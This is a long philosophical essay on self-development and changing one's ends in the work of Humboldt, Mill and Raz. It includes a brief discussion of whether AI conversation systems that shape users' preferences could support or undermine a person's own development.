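# Self-development as a value that calls for change: Humboldt, Mill, Raz and the influence of AI on what people want

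## Ends that are meant to change: the idea and its terms

Liberal philosophers use "self-development" to mean the growth of a person's powers, judgment and character through their own activity and choices and through contact with others. Some philosophers who value it think it extends to a person's aims, so that a good life includes examining what one lives for, testing it in practice and sometimes replacing it.

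Three writers gave the idea its best-known forms. Wilhelm von Humboldt, in *The Sphere and Duties of Government* (written 1791–92), held that the highest end of human beings is the full and harmonious development of their powers, which requires freedom and varied surroundings. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued for individuality, which is having desires, judgments and a character that are one's own because one has developed them. He also argued for "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life to find out in practice what they are worth. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defended personal autonomy, by which he meant being part author of one's life by choosing among worthwhile options.

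The terms used for this idea are inconsistent. Historians associate Humboldt's ideal with the German word *Bildung*, which means forming oneself through activity and contact with others. Mill never used the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* points out, although philosophers now count him among the main contributors to the subject. "Autonomy" also has several senses, including an ability that nearly every adult has and an ideal that few people reach. Much of the confusion about whether people ought to change their aims comes from switching between these two senses.

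### A lawyer becomes a nurse

Here, an end is something a person pursues for its own sake, such as a vocation, a faith or a friendship. A means is something a person pursues for the sake of something else. Many things are both, as when a teacher loves teaching and also needs the salary. The distinction still matters because there is a fairly clear standard for judging a means, which is whether it gets people what they are after, but no such standard is readily available for judging an end.

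A woman who gives up a legal practice after ten years and retrains as a nurse might be doing any of at least three things.

She may have gone into law to help people in trouble, then come to think she could help more of them on a hospital ward. Her income, colleagues and working hours all change, but she is pursuing the same end by a new means.

Or she may have practised law for its own sake. She loved building arguments and the standing that came with doing it well. Then, perhaps after months of looking after a dying parent, the arguments stop mattering to her and caring for the sick begins to matter in itself. She now has a new end, and nursing is not a better way of getting what she used to want, because she no longer wants it.

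Or she may have cared about justice all along, and thought it meant winning for clients what the law owed them. She comes to think that it has at least as much to do with who looks after people when they are helpless. Justice is then a reinterpreted end. She would say that she is still serving the same end, and in a way she is, but she now understands it differently and has to do different things to serve it.

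These stories look the same from outside because in each she resigns and takes a training course. They differ in what would bring her back to the law. If she has only changed her means, evidence that legal aid relieves more distress than nursing ought to bring her back. If she has a new end, that evidence would not change her mind. If she has reinterpreted justice, she would return only if she became convinced that her earlier understanding was right. She may not know which of these is true of her, and real cases are often mixtures. Here, "revision of ends" means giving up, replacing or reinterpreting an end, but not merely discovering a better means.

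### Required, enabled or permitted

Philosophers who praise openness to change may be making any of three claims, and the claims are easy to run together:

- a good life requires that a person revise some of his or her ends;
- a good life requires the ability to revise them, whether or not the person ever uses it;
- a good life permits revision, and is none the worse for it.

Suppose the lawyer stays. She practises for forty years, does good work, is content and never seriously wonders whether to do anything else. If a good life requires revision, hers lacks something, however well she served her clients. If it requires only the ability to revise, her life meets the requirement as long as she could have questioned her vocation and left it if she had found reason to, which we cannot tell from her career. If revision is merely permitted, neither staying nor leaving would make her life worse.

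The claims differ in strength. Anyone who holds that people must revise their ends has to grant that they need the ability to do so, and anyone who values that ability will normally grant that using it does not spoil a life. The inferences do not run the other way, so a good argument for being able to leave the law is not yet an argument for leaving it. Some views reject even the weakest claim, that revision is permitted. Mill described, with open hostility, a Calvinist theory of life in which self-will is the great offence and all human good lies in obedience. On that theory, a believer who changed course because another life suited her better would have done wrong.

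Humboldt's chapter on the individual comes closest to the claim that revision is required. He wrote that every human being must strive "ceaselessly" towards individuality, and that in man, unlike in plants, the blossom fades only to make way for a finer one. But he was writing of powers and forms of character, which a person might go on developing within a single vocation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* makes the claim about ability in almost pure form. It defines autonomy as the capacity to examine one's basic desires and values critically, change them where one finds reason to, and act on those one endorses after reflection. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall describes but does not adopt the conception closest to bare permission, on which a life is autonomous so long as the person autonomously chose it.

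Wall illustrates that last conception with Mill's discussion of polygamous marriage among the Mormons. Mill supposed that the women entered these marriages freely, but he thought that such marriages put them in chains. If one real choice at the outset is enough for autonomy, these women led autonomous lives even if they never revised that choice and lost the ability to do so. Wall prefers to think of autonomy as a continuing pattern of living, because otherwise the account leaves out what such women lose after they marry.

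Neither Mill nor Raz fits neatly under any one of the claims. Mill thought that people develop their faculties only by choosing, which seems to mean that they must use the ability to choose and not just have it. Yet when he listed what a person needs in choosing a plan of life, he ended with the firmness and self-control to hold to the decision. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, reports that Raz distinguished autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as an achievement, and held that the capacity is valuable only because its exercise is. Raz also wrote of people fashioning their destiny "through successive decisions throughout their lives". Such people would have to use their ability to choose, but they would not quite have to revise their ends, because a decision can confirm an end as well as overturn it.

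The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes basic from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible account has to credit most adults with it. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps very few people attain. Someone who claims that a good life requires the ability to revise one's ends can set the bar near the basic level. Requiring actual revision sets a standard much closer to the ideal, and means accepting that a great many contented and useful people fall short of it.

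How bad it would be to fall short depends on what "a good life" means. Wall distinguishes ideals of personal excellence from the ingredients of well-being, which make a life go well for the person living it. He reads Mill's individuality as an ideal of excellence and, for his own argument, treats autonomy as part of well-being. So one could admire the lawyer who remakes herself at forty more than the colleague who doesn't change, and still doubt that she is better off.

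### Counting a loss as a success

Most ends come with a reason to resist losing them. A man who loves his friends does not want to stop caring about them, even if he knows that he would feel no grief once he had stopped. A believer avoids what might erode her faith. Part of pursuing something for its own sake is seeing the prospect of becoming indifferent to it as bad.

Reasons of this sort also accumulate. A 2025 chapter, *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, discusses Raz's idea that people create some of their own reasons and values as part of creating their lives, and finds him not entirely clear about how this happens. The lawyer's case is a rough example. After ten years, she has clients who rely on her, unfinished cases and a reputation she worked to earn, which give her reasons to stay that she would not have had if she had never started.

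A person who values self-development sees all this and still counts some such losses as successes. A lawyer who becomes a nurse can say both that her years in the law were worth having and that leaving was one of the better things she did. Ordinary ends do not allow a loss to count as a success. Nobody who cares about a friendship for its own sake counts its mere fading as an achievement of the friendship. The value of growth itself, Humboldt's "true end of Man", stays the same while the person's vocations, faiths and friendships change.

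However, only some losses of ends count as self-development. If the lawyer stops caring about her work because she is exhausted, or because someone has covertly influenced her, she has lost an end and her powers may be no greater. Novelty alone doesn't count either. Mill mocked a public that would tolerate a change of fashion once or twice a year provided everyone changed together, which he called change for change's sake.

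Self-development also requires people to hold their ends firmly enough that giving them up means something. Someone ready to drop any project at the first attractive alternative has very little to revise. Wall says we have an interest both in carrying out the plans that matter to us, resisting temptations to depart from them, and in being open to new ways of living that may lead us to change those plans. He adds that making binding commitments is an important way of living on one's own terms. A marriage between equals closes off future options, but it would be odd to call it a defeat for self-direction because of that. A defender of self-development therefore has to say when it is better to keep an end and when it is better to give it up, and Humboldt, Mill and Raz leave much of that to the person's own judgment.

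### From Humboldt to Mill, and Raz

Humboldt (1767–1835) is best known for designing Prussia's system of education and founding the University of Berlin. He wrote his book on the limits of the state before that, as a young man. According to Burrow's *Editor's Introduction* (1969) to a later English edition, he expected trouble with the Prussian censors and did not publish it, though sections came out in two periodicals, one of them Schiller's. Joseph Coulthard's English translation appeared in 1854 as *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, a title Coulthard chose. The German title translates more literally as "Ideas towards an attempt to determine the limits of the effectiveness of the state".

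The translation came out around the time Mill began to think of writing an essay on liberty. When *On Liberty* appeared five years later, its epigraph was a sentence of Humboldt's on the essential importance of human development "in its richest diversity". Burrow remarks that English students of the history of political ideas probably know Humboldt best as the author of that sentence. In his third chapter Mill also quotes Humboldt by name on the end of man and on the two things that development requires, "freedom, and a variety of situations". He returns to the passage near the close of the chapter to complain that the variety was shrinking in England every day. Wall uses "variety of situations" for what philosophers now call an option set, the range of choices open to a person, and credits the phrase to Mill rather than Humboldt.

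Mill adopted Humboldt's ideal of self-development but not his politics. *Self–Development and the Liberal State* (1999) finds self-development central to both thinkers, but Humboldt wanted a state that provides only security, while Mill defended an active one that helps create the material and institutional conditions people need to develop. The article traces the disagreement partly to different conceptions of self-development and partly to different beliefs about what it depends on in practice.

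Raz (1939–2022) was a philosopher of law, morality and politics. In *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy, Finnis calls him the outstanding investigator, over half a century, of how legal norms relate to moral and other standards. Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* belongs to the same liberal tradition as Mill's essay, but it takes a position on a question that later liberals had made central, whether a state may favour some ways of life because they are good. Raz held that it may, a view called perfectionism. The opposing view is called neutrality. On Burra's reading, Raz held that personal autonomy is valuable in itself and that governments sometimes have a duty to promote it, but that it is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good.

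### Influence by conversation

None of these writers thought that people form their ends alone. Humboldt believed that individuals develop by taking in what they admire in others, and he said that those who set out to influence others "especially" must keep their eyes on the individuality of the people they influence. Mill worried that men much like their readers were doing the public's thinking for them through newspapers. But a newspaper in 1859 printed the same words for everyone and could not respond to what readers said.

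An AI system that a person talks to every day can do both. Suppose the lawyer, still undecided, types out her complaints about the firm and asks what she should do. The reply may keep to means and suggest a smaller practice with better hours. It may describe nursing so attractively that she begins to want something she had never considered. Or it may tell her that she has really cared about looking after people all along, and she may come to believe it. The last two replies are instances of preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants. This can happen without her or the company that built the system intending it. A friend might have said the same things, and most philosophers in this tradition would have welcomed the friend's influence. The question is whether ends that a person forms or gives up in conversation with such a system can be her own development, in the sense that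 Humboldt, Mill and Raz cared about, and what the conversation would have to be like for that to be possible.

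## Humboldt: developing one's powers through freedom and variety

Humboldt wrote his book on the limits of the state in answer to a friend. According to *Raico on Wilhelm von Humboldt*, the friend was Karl von Dalberg, who favoured the "enlightened" paternalism then common among German governments and pressed Humboldt to write down his own views. Humboldt thought that political writers had worked hard on who should govern but had neglected how far any government should reach. He believed that nobody could answer the second question without first saying what a human life is for, which he tried to do in his second chapter.

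### One power at a time

Humboldt sets out his ideal, the harmonious development of a person's powers, in the chapter *Of the Individual Man*. The German original, *Ideen zu einem Versuch, die Grenzen der Wirksamkeit des Staats zu bestimmen*, calls this development *Bildung* and the powers *Kräfte*, which also means forces. Humboldt never lists the powers, but when he praises the ancients he mentions imagination, depth of thought and strength of will. He cared more about using a power than about what it wins, and thought that a conqueror takes more pleasure in the victory than in the land. *Humboldt, the State, and Human Potential*, an essay in the online forum of Liberty Fund, an American foundation, finds the same emphasis in his vocabulary. It counts 70 uses of "force" and 34 of *Bildung*, against 39 of *Sorgfalt*, the state's solicitude for its subjects' happiness.

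Humboldt thought people could develop all their powers harmoniously by combining powers they have mostly used separately. This looks impossible at first, because a person can act with only one power at a time. People who spread themselves over many activities weaken their energy, and people who concentrate on one become one-sided. But at each period of life, a power that has almost died out and one that has barely begun to appear can both contribute to what the person is doing now. Humboldt advised people to use more of their powers in their work rather than merely working on more things.

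The lawyer who becomes a nurse shows what this might mean. If she stops using her legal training, she has exchanged one single activity for another, but if she questions a hurried diagnosis as she once questioned witnesses, she is using an old power in a new setting. She could also have stayed in the law and brought to her clients the patience she learned caring for a sick parent.

Humboldt held that even over a whole lifetime each person reaches only one of the perfections open to human beings, so people have to take in what others have developed. To do this, they must be close enough to understand each other and independent enough to turn what they take in into something of their own. They must also differ enough to find something to admire in each other, but not so much that they fail to understand each other. His main example is the union of man and woman. Young, in *Beyond the Union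 of Social Unions*, points to another model from Humboldt's own life, a secret society of three women and three men that he founded in Berlin with the salon hostess Henriette Herz for their mutual moral improvement. Humboldt had tired of it by the early 1790s.

In the third chapter of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt wrote that people should try to grasp each other's individuality, respect it, and influence it only by showing themselves and letting the other person compare the two. He thought that whatever people receive from outside is only seed, which their own activity has to make grow. So a conversation can be part of someone's development only if that person does the comparing and absorbing. If an adviser hands over a finished account of what the listener has really wanted all along, the listener hasn't done that work. An AI system that mostly agreed with its users would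 also fail to help them develop, because it would offer them too little that differed from themselves.

### Oppression through circumstances

Humboldt asked for a variety of situations as well as freedom because even the freest person develops less in uniform surroundings. He considered the two conditions in a sense one, because variety always results from freedom and because one kind of oppression shapes people's surroundings instead of restricting the people themselves. In Coulthard's translation, this oppression gives circumstances "a peculiar impress of its own". Humboldt's German phrase, *beliebige Gestalt* (an arbitrary shape), makes it clearer that someone else has decided what the surroundings will be like.

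Humboldt wrote in his first chapter that ancient states interfered directly with people's inner lives by making them live and be educated together. Modern states, he thought, restrict the person less but give a constricting form to the things around him. He complained that farming, crafts, trade, the arts and even the sciences all took their direction from the state. Under such a government, a weaver's son might be legally free to enter any trade but find that he could make a living only in the ones officials supported. Humboldt thought such people could still fight external fetters with inner strength.

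Humboldt concluded that reason can wish for only one condition for human beings, in which individuals have the most complete freedom to develop from within and only individuals shape even physical nature, according to their needs and inclinations and within the limits of their powers and rights. Taken literally, this is impossible, because people share their surroundings. When one landowner drains a marsh, his neighbours lose it too. His rights may settle whether he is allowed to drain it, but they do not stop a thousand free landowners from making the whole country look the same.

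Humboldt thought that each age had less variety than the one before, because people had cleared the forests, drained the marshes and come into closer contact with one another, although he added that a richer intellectual and moral variety had replaced the physical kind. These changes can all happen without coercion, so his own history counts against his claim that freedom always produces variety. Doering (2004), in *Philosopher of Freedom*, an admiring account by the director of a German liberal institute, also doubts the connection. He observes that the Gulag helped to make Solzhenitsyn a great writer, whereas assembly-line work under a free contract can drive all excellence out of a person. If AI makes culture more uniform, as some people fear, this may happen through its users' free choices.

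### The state confined to security

Humboldt applied his principle to government in the third chapter. He wrote that a state can aim to promote happiness or only to prevent evil, and that the evil can come from nature or from other people. He called protection against other people "security" and everything else "positive welfare", including poor relief, support for farming and trade, and even measures against natural disasters. He held that all positive welfare does harm.

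The harm depends partly on how a government acts. It can command or encourage single actions, arrange citizens' circumstances so that acting otherwise becomes difficult, or shape their thoughts and feelings until they want what it wants. In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt considers the last method the most restrictive, because it affects the source of many actions at once. But he adds that controlling single actions also changes character eventually, if repetition turns those actions into habits.

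Humboldt's main argument is that people who are often told what to do give up what spontaneity they have left. They feel relieved of responsibility for what others are managing, and think they have done enough if they wait for instructions and follow them. They blame their failures on whoever arranged their situation, and leave the care of their neighbours to the state. Humboldt extended the argument to advice. He thought the best teaching sets out all the possible solutions to a problem and lets the learner choose, or sets out the obstacles and lets the learner find a solution. A state instead announces the solution it prefers. Even if it only recommends that solution and gives its reasons, it accustoms citizens to looking to others for guidance.

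He also argued that whatever people have not chosen for themselves "remains alien" to their nature, so they do it with mechanical exactness. He thought officials' focus on results was especially damaging where people value something for its own sake, as in research, religion and marriage. He wanted the state to withdraw from marriage altogether and leave couples to make whatever contracts they liked.

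This supports a strong presumption against official guidance. It doesn't show that a state should provide only security, since governments can give some help, such as a pension, without directing how people live. Humboldt would have replied that dependence weakens people even without instructions. He compared states that promote welfare to physicians who prolong a disease while delaying death, and remarked that before there were physicians people knew only health and death. But he admitted that he was tracing state interference to its furthest consequences without regard to actual practice. He was also partly imagining the state he criticised, because, as one Liberty Fund essay notes, the state of his day lacked the administrative capacity to reach into society as modern states do.

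Humboldt's own idea that circumstances can oppress people is the best argument against his conclusion that the state should be minimal. No one forbids a labourer to join a salon, but a labourer who works every waking hour to feed a family has no time to do so. Young points out that most Prussians in 1792 lacked the resources, education and free time for the voluntary associations Humboldt relied on, and that his minimal state could not provide schools, a minimum standard of living or limits on working hours. Young also reports the historian Frederick Beiser's claim that Humboldt expressed serious doubts on this point in a letter of February 1793. Another contributor to the Liberty Fund (2021) exchange notes that the minimal state already taxes people by force to protect everyone equally, whatever they can pay, which makes it "a welfare state of sorts". If the state does that much for the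 sake of development, Humboldt needs a further reason why it may not also teach children to read.

### The reformer of Prussian schools

As head of public instruction in Prussia, Humboldt introduced elementary schools, a secondary school called the *Gymnasium*, and universities as stages of a single system meant to let people of any rank develop themselves. Doering records that he favoured abolishing military schools and closing those reserved for the nobility, and that he opposed special middle schools for pupils who were too poor for university or uninterested in it. The editorial commentary on Humboldt's *The Königsberg and the Lithuanian School Plan* (1809) emphasizes that he moved schooling from local clerics to the state, which wanted reliable citizens capable of government service.

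Young finds that the early Humboldt opposed any form of national education because it makes people uniform. Doering argues that his later conduct in office was consistent with this view. Humboldt gave universities autonomy over teaching and research, created no state monopoly and left home schooling legal. He also resigned after sixteen months because he could not carry out more drastic reforms. This is a fair defence of his university policy, but it is less convincing about the schools, where the state took over a task that the early book had mostly denied it. Humboldt did allow, in one sentence of that book's third chapter, that a true national education could teach the young as he recommended, by preparing them to find solutions for themselves.

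Young thinks that Humboldt changed his mind after Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, and came to believe that people also develop by taking part in public affairs. In a memorandum of 1819, Humboldt recommended local self-government partly for that reason. Whether or not he changed his mind, the reforms fit the premises of his early book better than its conclusion. A school that puts a peasant's child among unfamiliar subjects and people gives that child a variety of situations, which non-interference alone would not have done.

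### Freedom, struggle and war

*Wilhelm von Humboldt's freedom as epigenetic self-cultivation* argues that, for Humboldt, freedom from interference and self-realisation are intertwined, and the state has to secure the conditions for both. The paper rejects the view, often held by readers, that he is a defender of negative liberty, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's term for freedom from interference by others. It connects Humboldt's idea of freedom with epigenesis, an eighteenth-century biological theory that living things generate themselves in successive and unpredictable stages.

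The text gives good support for reading Humboldt's ideal as wider than negative liberty. He called freedom the possibility of a varied and indefinite activity, and if he had cared only about non-interference, he would have had no complaint about free people living in uniform surroundings. But the policy he derived from this ideal in 1792 hardly goes beyond negative liberty, since nearly everything he asked of the state was to leave people alone.

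Other critics object to the kind of development he admired. Humboldt called war "one of the most salutary phenomena for the culture of human nature" and regretted its gradual disappearance. Young reads this as the culmination of an ideal of *Bildung* through struggle with other people, one's surroundings and oneself. Doering replies that Humboldt opposed standing armies, justified no actual war, and was thinking of Greek citizens who defended their own city together. That clears him of militarism, but if people develop their powers through resistance, his ideal still gives hardship some value, and he says little about the people whom hardship only harms.

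### Powers or ends

Nothing so far requires anyone to give up a vocation, a faith or a friendship, since a person can use many powers in pursuing one end. Humboldt praised farming at greater length than any other occupation because he thought its yearly tasks teach patience, trust and thrift. He also wrote in *The Sphere and Duties of Government* that any pursuit can ennoble human nature, and that only the manner of pursuing it matters. He thought people do better when they love their work for its own sake than when they do it only for what it brings. So he cares much less about which ends people have than about their having ends at all.

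The first sentence of the second chapter is also evidence against reading Humboldt as a champion of changing one's aims. He wrote there that eternal and unchangeable reason, not "vague and transient desires", sets the end of man. Humboldt's German for the quoted phrase is *wechselnde Neigung*, changing inclination. He saw the fact that people's desires change as a reason not to be guided by them, and he did not regard the highest end as open to revision.

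Doering gives some support to the view that Humboldt's ideal leaves room for people's ends to change. He describes *Bildung* as a process that nobody can complete, and quotes the Humboldt scholar Clemens Menze, who held that self-education has a direction but no specific goal. If so, people cannot know in advance what they will become, and an end that someone adopts at twenty need not be final. Humboldt goes a little further in the third chapter, where he writes that close and varied contact with others is necessary to "destroy what cannot co-exist in proximity". Young takes him to mean that people learn from the company of others which of their traits to develop and which to eliminate or transform. This is the closest Humboldt comes to discussing the revision of ends, though he is still writing about character.

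To conclude from Humboldt's ideal that people should change their ends, one needs another premise. Perhaps the ability to judge what is worth pursuing is itself one of the powers people should develop. That seems plausible, since a person who never used this ability would hardly be a harmonious whole. But this premise supports only examining one's ends, and people who examine their ends may decide to keep them.

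A stronger premise is that some ends eventually stop developing new powers in a person, who can then keep growing only by taking up other ends. Some people would then need to revise their ends, though only as a means to growth. Humboldt's advice to multiply one's powers and not merely one's objects suggests that he would first have looked for room to grow within the old end. The premise gives the lawyer a reason to leave if, and only if, the law can no longer develop new powers in her, however attractive nursing looks.

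## Mill: individuality and experiments in living

Humboldt gave people a reason to develop their powers but little help in deciding which ends are worth pursuing. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill adopted Humboldt's ideal and added that people can find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. He thought few of his contemporaries did so. In his view, it never occurred to them to want anything that was not customary, so they had no unusual wishes to give up in order to fit in.

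### Custom as evidence

Mill objected to following custom merely because it is custom, but he did not want people to ignore it. He thought it absurd for people to live as though nothing had been known before they were born. He called customs "presumptive evidence" of what experience had taught the people who formed them. Adults still have to work out how far this evidence applies to their own cases, and Mill gave three reasons why they should not simply defer to it.

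The people who formed a custom may have had too narrow an experience or misread it. A farming family that warns its children against the city may know only about the relatives who came back. The family may also be right about most people and wrong about this child, because customs are made for "customary circumstances, and customary characters". Mill remarked that nobody can get boots that fit unless they are made to measure or there is a whole warehouse to choose from, and he asked whether it was any easier to fit a person with a life.

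His remaining reason applies even if the custom is good and suits the child. Someone who follows it only because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice "in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mill held that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they choose, and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He thought feelings also weaken when people keep acting on motives that do not fit their character, except where affection or the rights of others are at stake. A son who stays on the farm for his mother's sake therefore isn't stunting himself.

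An adviser with evidence from many more lives could correct the family's mistake about the city, and one who knew the child well could say whether farming suited him. The muscle argument would still apply, however good the advice, but only to unthinking conformity. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter on Mill's idea of individuality on The Victorian Web, points out that Mill does not object to a person who weighs the alternatives and decides that the customary life suits him best. So the argument gives people a reason to examine their ends but not, by itself, a reason to change them. The comparison with muscles is also imperfect, because muscles grow with almost any exercise, while judgment probably improves only when people find out how their choices turned out.

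### People and automatons

Mill admitted that others might guide a person along a good path without his using any of these faculties, but asked what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He imagined automatons in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of the most civilised countries with these automatons, though he considered those people "starved specimens" of what nature could produce.

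Mill's thought experiment keeps the products the same and changes the producers, so any loss must lie in the producers. It works better for prayer than for harvesting corn, since machine-harvested corn feeds people just as well but a prayer recited by a machine is hardly a prayer. And because Mill imagines replacing human beings, almost anyone would call the exchange a loss, including someone who thinks obedience is the highest virtue. To show that choosing matters, he needs to compare two people who do the same good things, one on his own judgment and the other under guidance. He suggests that comparison when he asks about comparative worth, but he supports his answer mainly by asserting that the most important thing human beings can perfect is themselves.

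Mill compared human nature to a tree, which has to grow on all sides according to its own inward forces, rather than a machine, which someone builds to a model. He thought a person's desires matter as much as his understanding, and wrote that someone whose desires and impulses are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. A person's own desires express his nature "as it has been developed and modified by his own culture", so a taste he has worked to acquire can be as much his own as one he was born with.

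Mill's remark about culture implies that people partly make the nature they later express, as well as discovering it. The image of the tree can mislead here, because an acorn can only become an oak. If people were like acorns, trying different lives would only show them what they already were. Ten observes that Mill never specifies how people can discover their potentialities, beyond holding that this requires freedom and variety of situations.

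Mill asked for firmness in holding to a decision, so he cannot have wanted people to keep changing direction. People also need firmness to learn much from trying a way of life. A nurse who resigns after a bad first week has learned only what one week of nursing is like. Mill gave no rule for how long a person should try a way of life before leaving it.

### What a few original people do for everyone

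Mill doubted that an appeal to self-development would persuade people who did not want liberty for themselves, so he argued that they would benefit from other people having it. Original people start new practices and notice when old truths no longer hold. They also think afresh about why good practices are worth following, which keeps others from following them mechanically.

Mill wrote that only a few people in the whole of mankind make experiments that would improve on established practice if others adopted them. But he thought that genius needs an atmosphere of freedom, and that other people are bad at recognising it in advance. He argued that if they could see what originality would do for them, it would not be originality. Exceptional people could claim only "freedom to point out the way", not a right to compel anyone. Mill thought it was to the average man's credit that he can follow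 such a lead with his eyes open.

This argument is in some tension with his remark about boots. If people differ as much as he said, one person's success shows little about whether the same life would suit anyone else. Mill's best answer is that an experiment gives others something to consider, but they must still adapt it to themselves. He wrote that people who notice how different someone else is can come to see the imperfection of their own type, or the chance of combining the advantages of both. Even an experiment that nobody copies can have this effect. He similarly attributed Europe's progress to the many different paths its classes and nations had taken. Each had wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none had succeeded for long.

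The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has developed this social side of the idea. In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Schliesser (2024) says that Muldoon treats experiments in living as collective and continuous, and thinks they also help people discover why some existing arrangements work. Schliesser finds a forerunner in Robert Owen, the manufacturer who presented his factory village at New Lanark as an experiment. Owen housed, schooled and drilled his workers according to principles he believed held for all people at all times, and he published no data that would let anyone check his results.

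Owen designed and judged the experiment, and the villagers were its subjects. The experimenters Mill had in mind choose for themselves to try a life, take the risk and judge the result. Someone who rearranges another person's surroundings to see what he will come to want is doing what Owen did. A company does the same when it varies how its AI system talks to users and keeps the version that brings them back most often.

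### Mill's own experiment

An end is harder to test than a means, because the end is the standard we test the means against. If the lawyer asks whether nursing gives her what she used to want from the law, she is treating nursing as a means again.

Anderson (1991) argues in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* that people can nevertheless test a conception of the good by living by it, and she takes Mill's own life as the model. A conception passes if it gives the person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling and that is, in words Schliesser quotes, "capable of explaining and resolving her predicament". Satisfaction alone would not be enough, because the conception also has to explain why she reached a crisis and why she recovered.

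Mill described the crisis in *Autobiography*. His father, James Mill, had educated him in the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that equal amounts of it are equally valuable, whatever their source. From the age of fifteen, Mill's one aim was to reform the world, and he identified his own happiness with it. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised that he would not. "The end had ceased to charm", he wrote, and he could not see how the means would ever interest him again. He went on working and even making speeches out of habit.

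Mill explained this with the psychology his father had taught him. On that theory, people love or hate things because experience has attached pleasure or pain to them, and educators should use praise and blame to attach pleasure to whatever benefits mankind. Mill now thought these attachments were artificial and that the habit of analysis dissolves them by separating ideas that only happened to occur together. His education had given him that habit before his feelings were strong enough to resist it. He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail.

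About six months later, Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel when he reached a scene in which a boy whose father has just died promises to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and was relieved to find that he could still feel. He had tried reading Byron at his lowest point, but it had only made him feel worse. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems, which he called "a medicine for my state of mind" because they expressed feeling, and thought coloured by feeling, in response to natural beauty. He concluded that people become happy only by pursuing something other than their own happiness for its own sake, and that cultivating a person's inner life is among the chief requirements of well-being.

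Anderson reads this as evidence against Bentham's account of the good. Mill had sincerely lived by that account, and it had failed him and offered no remedy. She thinks the pleasures that helped him recover involve recognising that something is excellent, which an account that measures only quantities of pleasure leaves out. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* makes a related point about Wordsworth, arguing that if Mill had valued the hills only because they set off pleasant feelings, anything else that set off the same feelings would have done as well, and he would again have felt that nothing in particular was worth caring about.

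As evidence, though, this is a single life with no comparison, and low spirits often lift with time. The same article notes a suggestion that some underlying condition turned Mill against Bentham's ideas and that he came up with the theoretical explanation afterwards. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the *Autobiography* "notoriously guarded" and notes that Mill cut emotional passages about his father between drafts. A follower of Bentham could also accept all the facts and say that Mill's teachers had trained his feelings badly and that poetry then happened to please him.

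Mill drew a narrower conclusion than Anderson does. He wrote that he never stopped believing happiness was the test of all rules of conduct and the end of life. His crisis is fairly good evidence that people don't become happy by aiming directly at happiness or by having approved pleasures drilled into them, but it is weaker evidence that something besides happiness is good.

Mill reinterpreted his ends more than he replaced them. He kept happiness as the highest end, changed his view of what it requires, and went back to working for reform with less excitement than before. He later compared his opinions in these years to a fabric that kept giving way in new places but that he never let fall to pieces. Whenever he took in a new idea, he could not rest until he had worked out how far it should modify the old ones.

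### When the experiment changes the judge

Mill judged his old way of life with feelings he had acquired by leaving it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows why this might be a problem. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. Beforehand, people cannot know what the new life would be like for them, so they cannot give it a value. Afterwards they can, but the preferences they use may be ones the experience gave them.

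Paul's argument is mainly about how to make such decisions rationally, but it also raises a doubt about experiments in living. A former lawyer who says after five years as a nurse that nursing is worth more than the law may have discovered something, or she may just have become the kind of person who likes nursing. A recruit who has spent five years in a harsh sect may be equally sure that he chose well. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill ranks pleasures by consulting people who have experienced both, but that does not help here, since trying the second life may have changed them.

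Paul's own answer is that people can choose a new experience to discover what it will be like and who they will become. Mill would have liked the spirit of this, but it gives people as much reason to join the sect as to become a nurse. Other philosophers reply that people can rely on the testimony of those who have already made the choice. This makes it easier to predict how the choice will turn out, although those people have been changed by it too. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests that people give weight to their past, present and likely future preferences. The latest preferences then don't decide the matter alone, but it is hard to say how much weight each should get.

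Anderson's test gives a different reply, because it requires the new outlook to explain the old trouble as well as to have the person's approval. That rules out some cases, but not the sect, whose leaders will tell the recruit that he used to be miserable because he was sinful. Mill's account contains a further test, whether a feeling survives analysis, though he did not state it as one. The feelings his father's education gave him had dissolved under analysis, but his delight in Wordsworth survived, and he concluded that he no longer had anything to fear from the habit of analysis. He told his friend Roebuck that even the most intense feeling of a sunlit cloud's beauty does not stop us from knowing that the cloud is water vapour.

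So people can ask whether a new end stands up to the kind of questioning that undermined the old one, and whether they are still free to question it. A sect that forbids doubt immediately fails this test. The test is not neutral, since someone with an education like Mill's will trust analysis more than other people do. But people can still apply it after the experiment has changed them, and nobody else could apply it for them.

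### Part of happiness, or a means to it

A man who follows excellent advice all his life and is content seems to have lost nothing if individuality is valuable only because it leads to happiness. But if individuality is part of happiness, he has missed something, however content he feels.

Mill's chapter supports both readings. He calls individuality "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness" and complains that people do not see its intrinsic worth, but he also spends many pages on its good effects. As Ten notes, this is consistent, because people can value a thing both for itself and for its effects. The difficulty is reconciling the intrinsic worth of individuality with Mill's utilitarianism, on which happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

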